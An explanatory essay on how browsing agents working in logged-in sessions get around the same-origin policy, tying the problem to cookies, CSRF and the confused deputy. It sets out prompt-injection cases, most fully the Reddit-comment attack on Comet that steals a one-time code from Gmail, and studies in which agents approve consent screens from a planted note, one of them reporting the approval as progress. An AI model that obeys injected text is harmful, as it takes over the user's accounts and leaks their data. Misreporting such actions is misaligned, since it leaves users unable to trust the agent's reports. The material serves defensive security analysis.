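# How browsing agents in logged-in sessions undermine the same-origin policy

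## What does the same-origin policy protect, and how?

The same-origin policy is a set of web browser rules that stop one website's code from reading or controlling another's content. Someone may be logged in to their bank and mailbox in two tabs and have an unfamiliar recipe blog open in a third. The blog's code runs in the same browser, and the policy is the main reason this is ordinarily safe. *Same Origin Policy*, a page by the web standards consortium W3C, gives the aim as letting people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones.

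A browsing agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates in a browser on a user's behalf, often while the user is logged in to accounts. It may read a recipe blog and the user's mailbox within the same minute and then act on either. The same-origin policy restricts less than its name suggests, and how much it still protects the user when an agent works across sites depends on what it does restrict.

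### Origins and sites

An origin is the combination of a web address's scheme (http or https), host (such as shop.example.com) and port, a number that identifies one service on a machine. Most addresses omit the port, so the browser uses the default, 443 for https and 80 for http. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard that defines the concept, states that two addresses share an origin only if all three parts are identical. The rest of the address, such as the path to a particular page, makes no difference.

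A site is a larger unit than an origin. It consists of the scheme and the registrable domain, which is the part of the host name that a person or company can register, such as example.com. So https://mail.example.com and https://shop.example.com are two origins on one site. The table compares five addresses with https://shop.example.com/basket.

| Address | Same origin? | Same site? | What differs |
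|---|---|---|---|
| https://shop.example.com/orders/17 | Yes | Yes | Only the path |
| https://shop.example.com:8443/basket | No | Yes | The port |
| https://mail.example.com/ | No | Yes | The host, though not the registrable domain |
| http://shop.example.com/basket | No | No | The scheme |
| https://shop.example.org/basket | No | No | The registrable domain |

The scheme is part of the origin because plain http is unencrypted. An attacker who controls a café's wifi can rewrite any page sent over http. If browsers treated the http and https versions of a shop as one origin, a script in the rewritten page could read everything on the encrypted one. To show why the host name matters too, Barth gives the example of a university that lets students publish pages at example.edu and runs its grading system at grades.example.edu. A student's page should have no access to the grades, even though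 both sites belong to the university. The origin is still a crude unit of protection. All the students' pages share one host and therefore one origin, so the browser doesn't protect them from each other.

No formula gives the registrable domain, which determines the site an address belongs to, because every registry sets its own policy. For www.example.com, the registrable domain is the last two labels. But web.dev's *"Same-site" and "same-origin"* explains that project.github.io is a site of its own, since unrelated people can each hold a name under github.io. Browsers therefore consult the Public Suffix List, a maintained table of the endings under which people can register names. In the current HTML standard, WHATWG's *Loading web pages* advises developers to compare origins instead of sites wherever they can, but some parts of the browser still rely on sites.

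### Reading, writing and embedding

The strictest rule concerns scripts, the programs that arrive with a page and run in the browser. A script works on its page through the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's live representation of the page. It can reach the DOM of any page from its own origin but, with a few narrow exceptions, not that of pages from other origins. In WHATWG's example, the browser raises a security error if a script from bank.example.com tries to examine a page from charity.example.org. The exceptions allow actions such as sending another window to a new address or passing it a message that the receiving page can ignore.

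Requests over the network follow looser rules, and here the policy is lopsided. MDN's *Same-origin policy*, from a widely used reference for web developers, sorts the cases into writes, embedding and reads:

- A page can usually write to another origin, that is, send it something. Links, redirects and form submissions all count. Microsoft's *Same Origin Policy Part 2* includes simply opening an address, especially one with a query string (the part after the question mark), since the address itself can carry data.
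- A page can usually embed content from another origin. It can show a foreign image, apply a foreign style sheet, run a foreign script or display a whole foreign page in a frame.
- A page's scripts usually cannot read what another origin sends back.

Browsers let pages send requests to other origins, despite the risks, because a link is such a request. W3C points out that if sending were banned, each origin could link only to itself and there would be no web. Browsers do limit the form of these requests. By default, a page can send another origin the two common types, GET (which asks for a page) and POST (which submits data), but it cannot send PUT or DELETE requests or add custom headers.

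The same-origin policy generally lets a page embed resources from other origins without letting it read them, but embedding still reveals some information. When a page includes a script from another origin, the browser runs that script with the page's full authority, so a shop that loads another company's library gives that company's code full access to the shop's origin. The shop's own code still cannot read the library's source text. Braun notes in *Origins, Sites and other Terminologies* that it can observe the script's side effects, such as new variables, and that these sometimes reveal private data. The embedding page can also learn an image's height and width.

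The same-origin policy is better at preventing one site from reading a user's data on another than at preventing it from changing that data. When a script on one origin sends a plain request to another, the browser delivers the request but doesn't let the script read the response. If the request was for a change, the server may already have made it. Attackers exploit this gap in cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which one site makes the user's browser send an authenticated request to another. W3C acknowledges that the policy cannot restrict sending the way it restricts reading.

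Browsers also give some content more authority within its origin than other content. An image has none, so it cannot read the page around it. An HTML document and the scripts inside it have full authority. Barth describes how websites rely on this difference when they host material from strangers, for example by serving an upload as an image so that the browser will never run it as code. Ordinary text in a paragraph is also inert, so a forum can display a stranger's comment next to a member's private messages, provided that it strips out anything the browser would execute.

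### Cookies and ambient authority

The web's basic protocol, HTTP, treats each request as if it came from someone new. Cookies let a server recognize a returning visitor. When a user types a correct password, the server replies with a short string and an instruction to store it. The browser stores the string and attaches it to later requests to that server. In the running example in *Cookies*, the revised cookie standard (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), the server sets a cookie named SID with the value 31d4d96e407aad42, and the browser returns the same name and value. The string is a session identifier, a hard-to-guess key with no meaning of its own, under which the server has recorded that this visitor logged in as a particular person.

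From then on, the server treats any request with the right cookie as the user's, without authenticating the user again. It has no direct way to tell whether the user clicked a button or some other page caused the request. Bingler and colleagues mention two weeks as a reasonable life for a typical session identifier, so an ordinary browser may hold live sessions at dozens of services.

Security engineers call this kind of permission ambient authority. It applies to every request a program makes, without the program choosing it for that request. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), the previous version of the cookie standard, attributes the problem to separating the name of a resource, which is its web address, from the permission to use it, which the cookie supplies. Because the browser adds the cookie by itself, anyone who can get the browser to open an address can choose the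 target and have the browser provide the credentials, without knowing what the cookie contains. Barth suggests putting a secret into the address itself, so that whoever names the resource must also hold the secret, but acknowledges that this is not a complete solution.

A browser attaches a site's cookies to requests for that site automatically, without the user choosing to present them each time. It can do this even when a different site triggered the request.

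Cookies also fit badly with origins because they are older than the modern definition of an origin. Browsers send a host's cookie to every port on that host. A server can extend its cookie to all subdomains of its domain, and foo.example.com can set a cookie that bar.example.com cannot distinguish from its own. The Internet Engineering Steering Group approved a revised standard in December 2025, according to its *Protocol Action* (2025). The revision keeps the warning about ambient authority almost unchanged but adds the SameSite attribute, which lets a server ask browsers to leave its cookie off some requests that start on other sites.

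The ban on reading is so important because of the login cookie. If browsers let scripts read replies from other origins and changed nothing else, a script on the recipe blog could request the user's inbox. The browser would attach the mail cookie as usual, the mail server would return the inbox, and the script could copy it.

### From Netscape to Site Isolation

Brendan Eich, who invented JavaScript in 1995, also created the same-origin policy. In *The Same-Origin Saga*, Eich (2012) recalled doing so "under duress" for versions 2, 3 and 4 of the Netscape browser, to protect a user's session with a website from interference by other sites. Pages could now carry programs, but from Navigator 2.0 on, scripts from one server could not access the properties of documents from another. *JavaScript Security*, a chapter of Netscape's programming guide, lists directory structures and the user's session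 history among the private information at risk.

Navigator 3.0 also offered data tainting, which marks data according to where it came from and follows the mark as scripts copy the data around. Barth reports that browser developers tried tainting and other ways of preventing exfiltration (the movement of private data to a place where an attacker can read it), but found them hard to implement. Browsers dropped tainting and kept a simpler check at the boundary between origins, which compares the two origins and then allows or refuses access.

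For years that check had no single definition. Zalewski (2008) surveyed the browsers of the time in *Browser Security Handbook, part 2* and found a collection of mechanisms that resembled each other only superficially. Internet Explorer ignored the port when a script on one page accessed another page, but not when a script made a network request. Some browsers let a locally saved file read other files on the disk. In December 2011, Barth's standard, RFC 6454, gave browser makers one procedure for computing an origin and one for comparing two origins. It also defined the Origin header, a line the browser includes in a request to show the server which origin caused it.

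The ban on reading data from other origins also blocked legitimate uses. A weather service had no clean way to let any page on the web use its forecasts until cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) allowed servers to opt in. When a script on one origin requests data from another, the browser includes an Origin header in the request. The server can respond with a header that names the origins it allows, and the browser gives the script the response only if that header covers the script's origin. For less common requests, such as DELETE, the browser first sends a preliminary query, called a preflight, and sends the real request only if the server permits it.

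CORS relaxes the ban on reading at the request of the server whose data is at stake, and adds no protection of its own. When Zalewski wrote, Firefox 3 had dropped an early version over security worries, and Microsoft was promoting a rival scheme that sent cross-origin requests only without cookies. The eventual design allows cookies but sets stricter rules for requests that carry them. A server can open public data to every origin with an asterisk, but, as http.dev's *Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS)* explains, the asterisk does not work for requests with credentials. To share data from a logged-in session, the server has to name the origin it is sharing with.

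All of these rules relied on the browser to enforce them in software, and in 2018 the Spectre attacks showed that this was not enough. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the discarded work measurably changes the timing of later operations. Researchers showed that JavaScript could use these timing differences to work out the contents of memory it had no permission to read, provided the memory was in the same operating-system process. Browsers at the time often put pages from different sites into one process, so a hostile page could read another site's data without any bug in the browser's own code.

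Google's answer was Site Isolation, which its engineers had originally started building to contain attackers who had taken over the part of the browser that draws pages. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Chrome gives each site its own process, even when a page from one site sits in a frame inside another, and relies on the operating system to keep the processes apart. A more privileged browser process handles cookies and checks requests from the other processes, on the assumption that any of them may be compromised. It also filters out most HTML, JSON and XML files from other sites before they reach a site's process. Images and scripts from other sites still get through, because pages are allowed to embed them.

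Site Isolation took almost 450,000 lines of code. In practice, it used 9 to 13 per cent more memory and slowed page loads by less than 2.25 per cent. Google switched it on for desktop users in Chrome 67 in 2018, and later on Android for sites that users log into, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*. Mozilla began rolling out its own version for Firefox in 2021 (The Hacker News, 2021).

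Browsers divide pages among these processes by site rather than by origin. Reis and colleagues chose the coarser unit because of document.domain, an old feature that lets pages on two subdomains agree to be treated as the same origin. It changed the origin in up to 13.4 per cent of page loads. Browser makers are now slowly removing it.

Separating sites into different processes also forced the Chrome team to examine the browser's own features. Session history, for example, can hold half-completed forms from many sites, so Chrome had to send each process only its own site's share. Reis and colleagues insist that a feature like autofill, which stores credit card numbers, must not give them to a site's process until the user indicates that the site should have them. A feature that handles data from every site needs its own rules because the check on scripts does not cover it. A browsing agent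 also handles data from every site, and far more of it than autofill does.

### How a browsing agent works

A browsing agent consists of a model and a surrounding program, often called a harness, that connects the model to a browser. The two run in a loop:

1. The harness captures the current page. Depending on the product it takes the page's text, a screenshot or the accessibility tree, which is the outline of headings, buttons and fields that browsers prepare for screen readers. Many agents combine these.
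2. The harness adds the capture to the model's context window, the one sequence of text and images that the model works from. The developer's instructions and the user's request are already in there, along with whatever remains of the pages from earlier steps.
3. The model chooses an action, such as clicking a certain button, typing a phrase into a field or opening an address.
4. The browser performs the action, the page changes, and the harness captures the result.

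Suppose a user asks an agent to add a parcel's delivery date to their calendar. The agent opens the shop's site, and the browser attaches the shop's cookie, so the page shows the user's orders. The text of that page enters the model's context window. The model finds the date and opens the calendar, where the browser attaches the calendar's cookie. The context window now holds text from two origins. The model types the date into a new entry and clicks to save it.

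The agent did what the user wanted by reading data from one origin and writing it to another. A script on the calendar's page could not have read the shop's order list unless the shop had allowed it through CORS. The model never received either cookie and did not need them. An agent in the user's everyday browser starts with access to every open session, which gives it far more authority than an agent that starts in a fresh browser on the provider's servers, where there are no logins until the user signs in.

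Even if Chrome keeps the shop and the calendar in separate processes, the agent's context window holds content from both. A screenshot can also cross the boundary within a single page, because it includes the contents of frames from other origins, which the page's scripts cannot read.

The model's context window has no firm boundary between instructions and other text. The user's request and the text of the shop's page both reach the model as parts of one sequence. Developers label these parts and train models to give the user's words priority over a web page's, but this priority is a learned tendency that the model may not always follow, whereas the browser's comparison of two origins gives the same result every time.

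Indirect prompt injection takes advantage of that by placing instructions in content that a model will read, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. Suppose a recipe blogger adds a line below a soup recipe asking any AI model that summarises the page to end with the word "tangerine". A reader who asks an agent for a summary gets the ingredients, the cooking time and then an unexplained "tangerine". The injection is indirect because the blogger never typed anything to the model, but left the instruction where a model was likely to read it. A comment under the recipe or white text on a white background would have worked just as well.

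The browser treats the tangerine line as ordinary text. The line contains no code, sends no request and accesses no other page, so a same-origin check has nothing to block. A website that removes every script from its visitors' comments would leave it in place. But once an agent has read the page, a line like this can influence what the agent clicks next, on whatever site the agent is using.

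## How can one website act inside another through a browsing agent?

A line of text like the recipe blogger's can also compromise a user's accounts. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib showed in August 2025 how a comment on the discussion site Reddit could lead an AI assistant through three of a user's accounts and give a stranger the means to take over one of them. The assistant was part of Comet, a web browser from Perplexity. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own browsing agent. They found the weakness while comparing that agent with other companies' products.

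### From a Reddit comment to a mailbox

In the demonstration, the user is logged in to Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail and opens a Reddit post. The browser sends Reddit the user's cookie and receives the page, which includes a comment containing the attacker's instructions for an AI assistant. Reddit's spoiler tag hides the instructions until a person clicks on it, but they are still in the page's text. The comment contains no script, so, as with the tangerine line, the same-origin policy has nothing to block.

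The user clicks Comet's button to summarize the page. The assistant may read the page because it is part of the browser, and the ban on reading other origins applies to scripts in web pages. An origin check would pass anyway, because the user is on Reddit and wants a summary of Reddit. But Comet sends part of the page to its model without separating the user's request from text that strangers wrote, so the model follows the comment's instructions as if the user had given them, with no further action from the user.

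The assistant opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address on it. Opening a URL needs no special permission, and the browser attaches the Perplexity cookie as usual. The browser would have stopped a script on the Reddit page from reading the account page, but it lets the assistant read each new page, just as it did the Reddit page.

The assistant now needs Perplexity to email the user a one-time password, a short code for logging in. Sites don't normally show a login form to someone who is already logged in, so Chaikin and Sahib used "perplexity.ai." instead of "perplexity.ai", adding a dot to the end of the host name. Both spellings lead to the same service, but a browser that compares hosts character by character treats them as different and doesn't send the existing session's cookie. This strict comparison normally protects the user, but here it helps the attack,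 because without the cookie Perplexity's server treats the visitor as logged out. The assistant then types in the email address and submits the form. The form is Perplexity's own, so submitting it makes no cross-origin request for the browser to check.

Perplexity emails the code to the user's Gmail account, assuming that only the user can read the user's mail. Nobody else has the user's password or cookie, but when the assistant opens the mailbox, the browser attaches Google's cookie and the assistant reads the code off the page.

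Finally, the assistant returns to Reddit and posts the email address and code as a reply to the attacker's comment. This is an ordinary request, in which a Reddit page submits a form to Reddit's server with Reddit's cookie. The usual checks cover where the request came from and where it is going, both of which are Reddit, but not where the text in the reply came from. The attacker reads the reply and uses the address and code to take over the Perplexity account.

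Brave reported the problem on 25 July 2025. Perplexity's first fix, two days later, was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that a later fix had worked, but after publishing the details on 20 August, Chaikin and Sahib found that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack. Perplexity had an earlier warning from the security firm Trail of Bits, which it had hired to test Comet before launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the firm's testers got the assistant to send out a user's Gmail messages during an audit in April 2025. Perplexity's security lead credited the firm with helping to close these gaps before launch. The problem came back and then outlasted several fixes, which suggests a weakness in the design more than a single faulty line of code.

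### What the policy took for granted

Chaikin and Sahib call the same-origin policy and CORS "effectively useless" against an assistant that follows a page's instructions. Yet every check in the trace worked as its designers intended. The checks protect the user only if certain assumptions about the browser and the person using it are true, and these assumptions mostly held before browsing agents.

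The same-origin policy relies on content from another site being able to act only as code, which the browser can tie to an origin. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the check formally. When page k runs a script, the browser labels the script's execution context with that page's origin, o(k). It labels data from page s with o(s) and gives the script that data only if o(k) = o(s).

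The same-origin check compares two origins. A script in the Reddit page would have had Reddit's origin, which doesn't match Gmail's, so the browser would have blocked it from reading the mailbox. The comment instead influenced the model, which left the browser with no execution context to label as Reddit's. The browser treated the visit to Gmail as the assistant's, and the assistant is allowed to work on every site. Wang and colleagues describe injected text as effectively a script for the agent, which would make it a script without an origin. The assumption failed when the model read the comment, and this led to the visits to the account page and the mailbox.

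Browsers and websites also treat clicks and typing as signs of what the user wants. The only relevant click Comet's user made was to ask for a summary. The assistant filled in the login form and posted the reply, and to the website each action looked like the user's own decision.

In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) asked agents to read a page about a billing export and summarize the next steps. In the attack version, the page contained a two-sentence note, worded as a routine office instruction, that linked to a consent screen on a different origin. Many services use such a screen to ask the account holder whether to give another company's software access to the account. The agents, running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, pressed the approval button, and one listed the approval as progress in its summary. In a second scenario, the agent registered an outside address to receive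 the account's billing events.

Without a defence, the unauthorized action succeeded in all 73 attack runs. When Hossen replaced the note with a harmless one, none of 92 runs sent the unauthorized request, so the note was the cause. The service was a mock-up with no login or second confirmation. A real service that requires the password again before granting access would be harder to exploit this way.

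In clickjacking, an older way of misdirecting clicks, a hostile page puts another site's real button in a disguised frame so that the user presses it without knowing. Websites can prevent this by forbidding other pages to frame them. But as Hossen points out, an agent opens the consent screen as a full page, so the ban doesn't apply.

Third, the policy relies on only the user carrying information from one tab to another. Users have always been able to copy a code from their email and paste it into a forum. Wang and colleagues call this a manual flow, which the user authorizes by performing it, and contrast it with the automated flows between origins that the policy exists to prevent. An agent's transfers are automated, but the agent makes them as a user would, by reading and typing. Comet's assistant did this when it copied the email address from the account page to the login form, and again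 when it copied the address and the code to Reddit.

A browsing agent can leak data from one origin to another even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a page and type the summary into a text box on the same page. If the page contains a frame from another origin, the agent may include the frame's contents in the summary and so pass them to the outer page.

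Checking origins whenever an agent types would have caught the transfer from Gmail to Reddit, but it would miss transfers within a single site. *SPIDES* (2026), which proposes controls on how browser agents move data, describes an attack on a social network in which a direct message instructs the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The message, the address and the profile all share an origin. Reddit's pages also mix private messages, public reply boxes and strangers' comments. Websites have kept these apart with their own software, which controls who may see what, but the agent sees everything that the user may see.

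### Trust zones and the paths between them

In January 2026, Trail of Bits published a more general account of such attacks. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) draws on tests of several agentic browsers, which the firm doesn't name because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. It blames inadequate isolation between four trust zones, meaning areas that hold different data and deserve different amounts of trust:

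- The chat context is the part of the agent on the user's side, including the conversation and the loop that runs the agent.
- Third-party servers usually run the model itself. Data that reaches them leaves the user's control.
- Browsing origins are the websites the user deals with. Each is a zone of its own, with its own private data.
- The external network is the rest of the internet, including attackers' websites and documents.

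Developers give an agent tools for actions such as fetching a page, reading the browsing history or clicking a button. Each tool opens a path between zones. Trail of Bits sorts the unsafe paths into four classes, and the Comet attack includes all four.

| Class | Where the data goes | In the Comet attack |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the external network into the chat context | The model receives the attacker's comment |
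| CTX_IN ("context in") | From a browsing origin into the chat context | The assistant reads the email address and the code |
| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | From the chat context into a browsing origin | The assistant enters the address in Perplexity's login form |
| CTX_OUT ("context out") | From the chat context to the external network | The assistant posts the address and the code where the attacker can read them |

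The harm depends on which classes an attacker can combine. With INJECTION alone, an attacker can plant false information in the conversation. Adding CTX_OUT lets the attacker extract whatever the conversation already contains, which may be nothing of interest. With CTX_IN as well, the attacker can have the agent fetch private data and then send it out. A less obvious danger of REV_CTX_IN is that an agent could log the user in to the attacker's account. The user might then enter private information there, believing the account to be their own.

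A theft like the one in Comet requires the agent to take in an attacker's text, read private data and send some of that data out, so blocking any one of these steps would stop it. The first step, injection, is probably the hardest to block without making the agent useless, because any tool that reads a web page for the user can also bring in an attacker's text.

The zones in the list overlap. Reddit is a browsing origin because it holds the user's private messages, but it also displays text from anyone who signs up, which makes it resemble the external network. Trail of Bits acknowledges that its model is simplified and warns that any site showing other users' content can carry an injection. A list of trustworthy websites would therefore not guarantee that the text on them is trustworthy.

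One of the firm's short-term remedies is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser that has none of the user's cookies, history or stored data. The agent then can't access the user's existing accounts, even for useful tasks, unless the user logs in again inside that browser. Products differ in how much of this separation they adopt.

### Where the agent runs and which logins it gets

An attacker who takes control of an agent gets its existing sessions and powers, which depend a good deal on where the agent runs.

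| Where the agent runs | Logins it starts with | Other privileges |
|---|---|---|
| Built into the user's everyday browser | The user's current sessions | From summarizing one page to clicking and typing on any site |
| In an extension to the everyday browser | The user's current sessions | Whatever the user grants at installation, often reading and changing data on every site |
| In a separate browser on the user's computer | None, except for imported cookies and earlier logins there | Acting in that browser's sessions, and in some designs reading local files |
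| In a remote browser on the provider's servers | None, except for earlier logins there | Acting in that browser's sessions, without access to the user's files |

According to Trail of Bits, Perplexity's Comet browser keeps the user's cookies and browsing data on the user's machine, while the chat and agent sessions run on Perplexity's servers. An attacker doesn't need to steal a cookie, because the assistant can have the browser open a page and then read the result.

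Built-in agents vary widely in what they can read and do. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven products in January and February 2026, six of them built into a browser. All seven could read pages as the logged-in user saw them, although OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser required the user to switch its agent to a logged-in state first. Firefox's AI Mode was the most limited. It gave the model the text of the outer page when the user clicked a button, left out any frames, and seemed unable to act on the page. Microsoft's Copilot in Edge read tabs from different origins without requiring the user's permission, but it couldn't click or type. Comet, Gemini in Chrome, and Atlas in its agent mode could all read frames from other origins and enter text.

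Roesner and Kohlbrenner also asked the agents to do whatever a test page instructed. Atlas in agent mode complied, while Comet and Gemini refused. The test was crude, and better-crafted text might still succeed against the agents that refused. Their main conclusion is that when an agent can both reach across origins and act, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the model's resistance to injected instructions.

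An agent in a browser extension, a program that users add to their browser, works with the sessions already open there. Its powers come from permissions that the user approves at installation. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* lists permissions to read and change all data on all websites and to use the page debugger, a developer tool for inspecting and controlling pages. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* explains that the debugger permission lets its model, Claude, click, type and take screenshots.

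Such permissions are broader than most tasks need, so the companies add their own limits. By default, OpenAI's extension asks the user for permission before it interacts with each new website, but the user can turn these requests off. OpenAI's software enforces this limit, because Chrome has already granted the extension access to every site.

The debugger and scripting permissions can let an agent do more than click. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Claude's extension would run its own JavaScript on a page at the user's request, even inside frames from other origins. None of the built-in agents did this in their tests. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise particular caution with the extension because code that runs inside a page can do nearly anything the page's own scripts can. The extension refused to follow the instructions on their test page, so their demonstration of what the code could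 do did not include a working injection.

In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven extensions and found that they share a common design. One of the browsers, BrowserOS, even implements its agent as a preinstalled extension. In this design, small scripts in each web page pass its content to a background process, which the browser trusts more than it trusts the pages. The background process takes the user's request, consults the model and carries out the actions. It therefore brings together content that Site Isolation had kept apart.

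Some developers use a framework such as Browser Use, which controls an ordinary browser from outside through automation software (*What It Is, Not What It Says*, 2026). *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) notes that such an agent typically starts in a fresh browser with no logins. The agent still runs on the user's computer and can reach the files there.

AI companies also put browsers inside their own desktop apps. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes one with its own cookies and settings, so someone who is logged in to a site in Chrome may have to log in again. The browser in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, is also separate, but users can import cookies from their everyday browser, and it keeps later logins for future sessions. An agent using one of these browsers therefore has only the logged-in sessions that the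 user imports or starts there, whereas an agent built into the user's everyday browser has the user's sessions from the start.

A remote browser runs on the provider's machines. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* states that the cloud browser doesn't use the tabs, passwords, cookies or logins in the user's personal browser. The cloud browser keeps logins that the user creates inside it. Shapira and colleagues call this semi-stateful, because the agent is isolated from the user's computer but doesn't start afresh each time.

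OpenAI has tried nearly all of these designs. Atlas, the browser it launched in October 2025, also had a logged-out mode in which the agent used no existing cookies. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page on Sahib's website, says OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. The browser stopped working on 9 August 2026. In October, OpenAI brought its agent features to a Chrome extension. The extension can act on sites where the user is already signed in and has about 7 million users, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* (2026). OpenAI's customers can now choose between the extension, the desktop app's browser and the cloud browser.

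In an attack like the one on Comet, an assistant using a remote browser with no logins would open the account page and find a login form, and it would have no mailbox to read. If the user had signed in to Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail in that remote browser, the attack could run there much as it did in Comet. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* (2026) made this point when OpenAI's cloud browser began to keep users signed in that August. A separate browser protects the accounts that the user doesn't sign in to there, but the agent can still carry text between the accounts that are signed in.

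## What do the confused deputy and cross-site request forgery teach about hijacked agents?

The attacker in the Comet demonstration never had access to the user's mailbox, but got the assistant to use its own access. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority tricks it into using that authority for them. The term comes from an incident with a compiler in the late 1970s. The best-known confused deputy on the web is the browser itself, in cross-site request forgery.

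### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers could give the compiler the name of a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used in a file called STAT, in the same directory. Tymshare's staff gave the compiler special permission to write to files in SYSX so that it could update STAT.

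SYSX also contained BILL, the file that held the company's billing records. A customer learned of this file and gave its name to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers and rejects several checks that the compiler might have made. The compiler could have refused to write outside the customer's directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused to write debugging output in SYSX, but some people had a right to put files there. If it had refused only the name BILL, someone would have had to add every new sensitive file to a list of forbidden names. The code that wrote the debugging output was originally correct, but it became dangerous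 when the staff gave the compiler its extra permission.

According to Hardy, the compiler failed because it had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. It was supposed to use its own permission for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging output. But its request to the operating system contained only a file name, so the operating system couldn't determine which authority to apply.

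Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use before opening a file. If the compiler chose the customer's authority, a request to open BILL would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and other resources besides files needed protection. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and grant permission to use it.

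### A forged bank transfer

In cross-site request forgery, the browser is the deputy. Suppose a bank has a transfer form that produces a request for an address like this one:

`https://bank.example.com/transfer?to=4417&amount=500`

An attacker with an account at the bank can study the form and work out the address for a transfer to that account. The attack then takes four steps:

1. The user logs in to the bank, and the browser stores the session cookie.
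2. In another tab, the user opens a recipe blog that contains an image. The attacker has given the transfer address as the image's location.
3. The browser requests the image. It can't know that the address leads to something else until the reply arrives, so it sends the request with the bank's cookie attached.
4. The bank's server recognizes the cookie and transfers the money.

The server replies with a confirmation page. The blog's scripts can't read it, but the transfer has already happened. If the bank accepts only POST requests, the attacker can use a script that submits a hidden form. Websites now defend against this with secret tokens in forms and with SameSite cookies.

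*Cross-Site Request Forgeries* (Zeller and Felten, 2008) traces the problem to login methods such as cookies, which identify the user's browser but not what the user wants. As in Hardy's story, the authority and the choice of target come from different sources. The user's login supplies the cookie, the blog supplies the account number, and the bank receives both in one request.

Programmers knew about the flaw before it had a settled name. The cookie standard of February 1997 already mentioned it, according to a participant in a mailing-list exchange in *Announcement* (Robert, 2007). *ClientSideTrojan*, a page from the developers of the web publishing system Zope, describes an administrator who logs in to a server's control panel, later opens a stranger's web page and unwittingly deletes the company's main website. Websites could check who users were and what they were allowed to do, but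 not whether they meant to do it. Sitaker discussed the Zope page in May 2000 in *"ClientSideTrojan" bug* and called the flaw a confused-deputy problem.

The current name dates from June 2001, when Peter W proposed the abbreviation CSRF, pronounced "sea surf", in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*. Burns (2005), in *Cross Site Reference Forgery*, identifies him as Peter Watkins. One of Watkins's examples was an image address that would make a share-trading site exchange a user's Microsoft shares for Red Hat shares. The user wouldn't know about the trade, and often the attacker wouldn't either.

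Zeller and Felten examined about ten popular websites and found that four had serious flaws that allowed such attacks. The most alarming flaw was at ING Direct, then the fourth-largest savings bank in the United States. A hostile page could make the user's browser send nine requests that opened a new checking account, moved savings into it, added the attacker as a payee and sent the money. Encryption didn't help, because the requests came from the user's own browser.

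At MetaFilter, a community weblog, an attacker could forge a request that changed the email address on a user's account to the attacker's own. The attacker could then use the "Lost Password" page to have the user's current password emailed to that address. Like the attack on Comet, this one took over an account through a feature for people who can't log in. On YouTube, an attacker could forge nearly any action, including adding themselves to a user's friends list to see private videos. In October 2008, Zeller reported in *Popular Websites Vulnerable to Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks* that all four sites had fixed the problems.

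### The compiler, the browser and the agent

Hossen applies Hardy's analysis to browsing agents. The user's session supplies the authority and the page supplies what Hossen calls the designation, such as which access request to approve or which address to enter, with no check that the two belong together.

| | Compiler | Browser | Browsing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What authority it has | The customer's, plus its own permission to write in SYSX | The user's logins, through cookies | The user's logins, plus the ability to read pages from many origins |
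| Who supplies the harmful instruction | The customer running it | A page the user visits | Anyone whose text the agent reads |
| What form the instruction takes | A file name | A complete request | Ordinary language |
| What the attacker learns | Nothing from the billing file, which the compiler only overwrites | Usually nothing | Potentially anything the agent can read and send out |

At Tymshare, the person running the compiler caused the damage. In cross-site request forgery and agent hijacking, the instruction comes from a third party, and the person using the browser or agent is the victim. This difference matters because some researchers define a confused deputy more narrowly. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies the term only when the agent may access a resource but the user who gave it the task may not. In its example, an employee without access to the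 personnel database asks the company's agent, which has access, to list everyone's salaries.

This definition fits the compiler but excludes the forged bank transfer and the attack on Comet. The bank's customer is allowed to make transfers, and Comet's user is allowed to read the mailbox. Checking the user's permissions would stop the salary request but allow the forged transfer and the Comet attack. To cover all three, the definition would have to depend on the permissions of whoever supplied the instruction, such as the author of the Reddit comment, who had no right to read the user's mail.

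### What a hijacked agent can do that a browser cannot

An attacker using CSRF has to write every request in advance. For the ING attack, Zeller and Felten needed the exact name and value of each field, down to the coordinates of a click on the "continue" button. They also had to assume that the user had not already added another payee to the checking account, because the hostile page couldn't read the bank's replies. An agent could open the list of payees and choose the right one.

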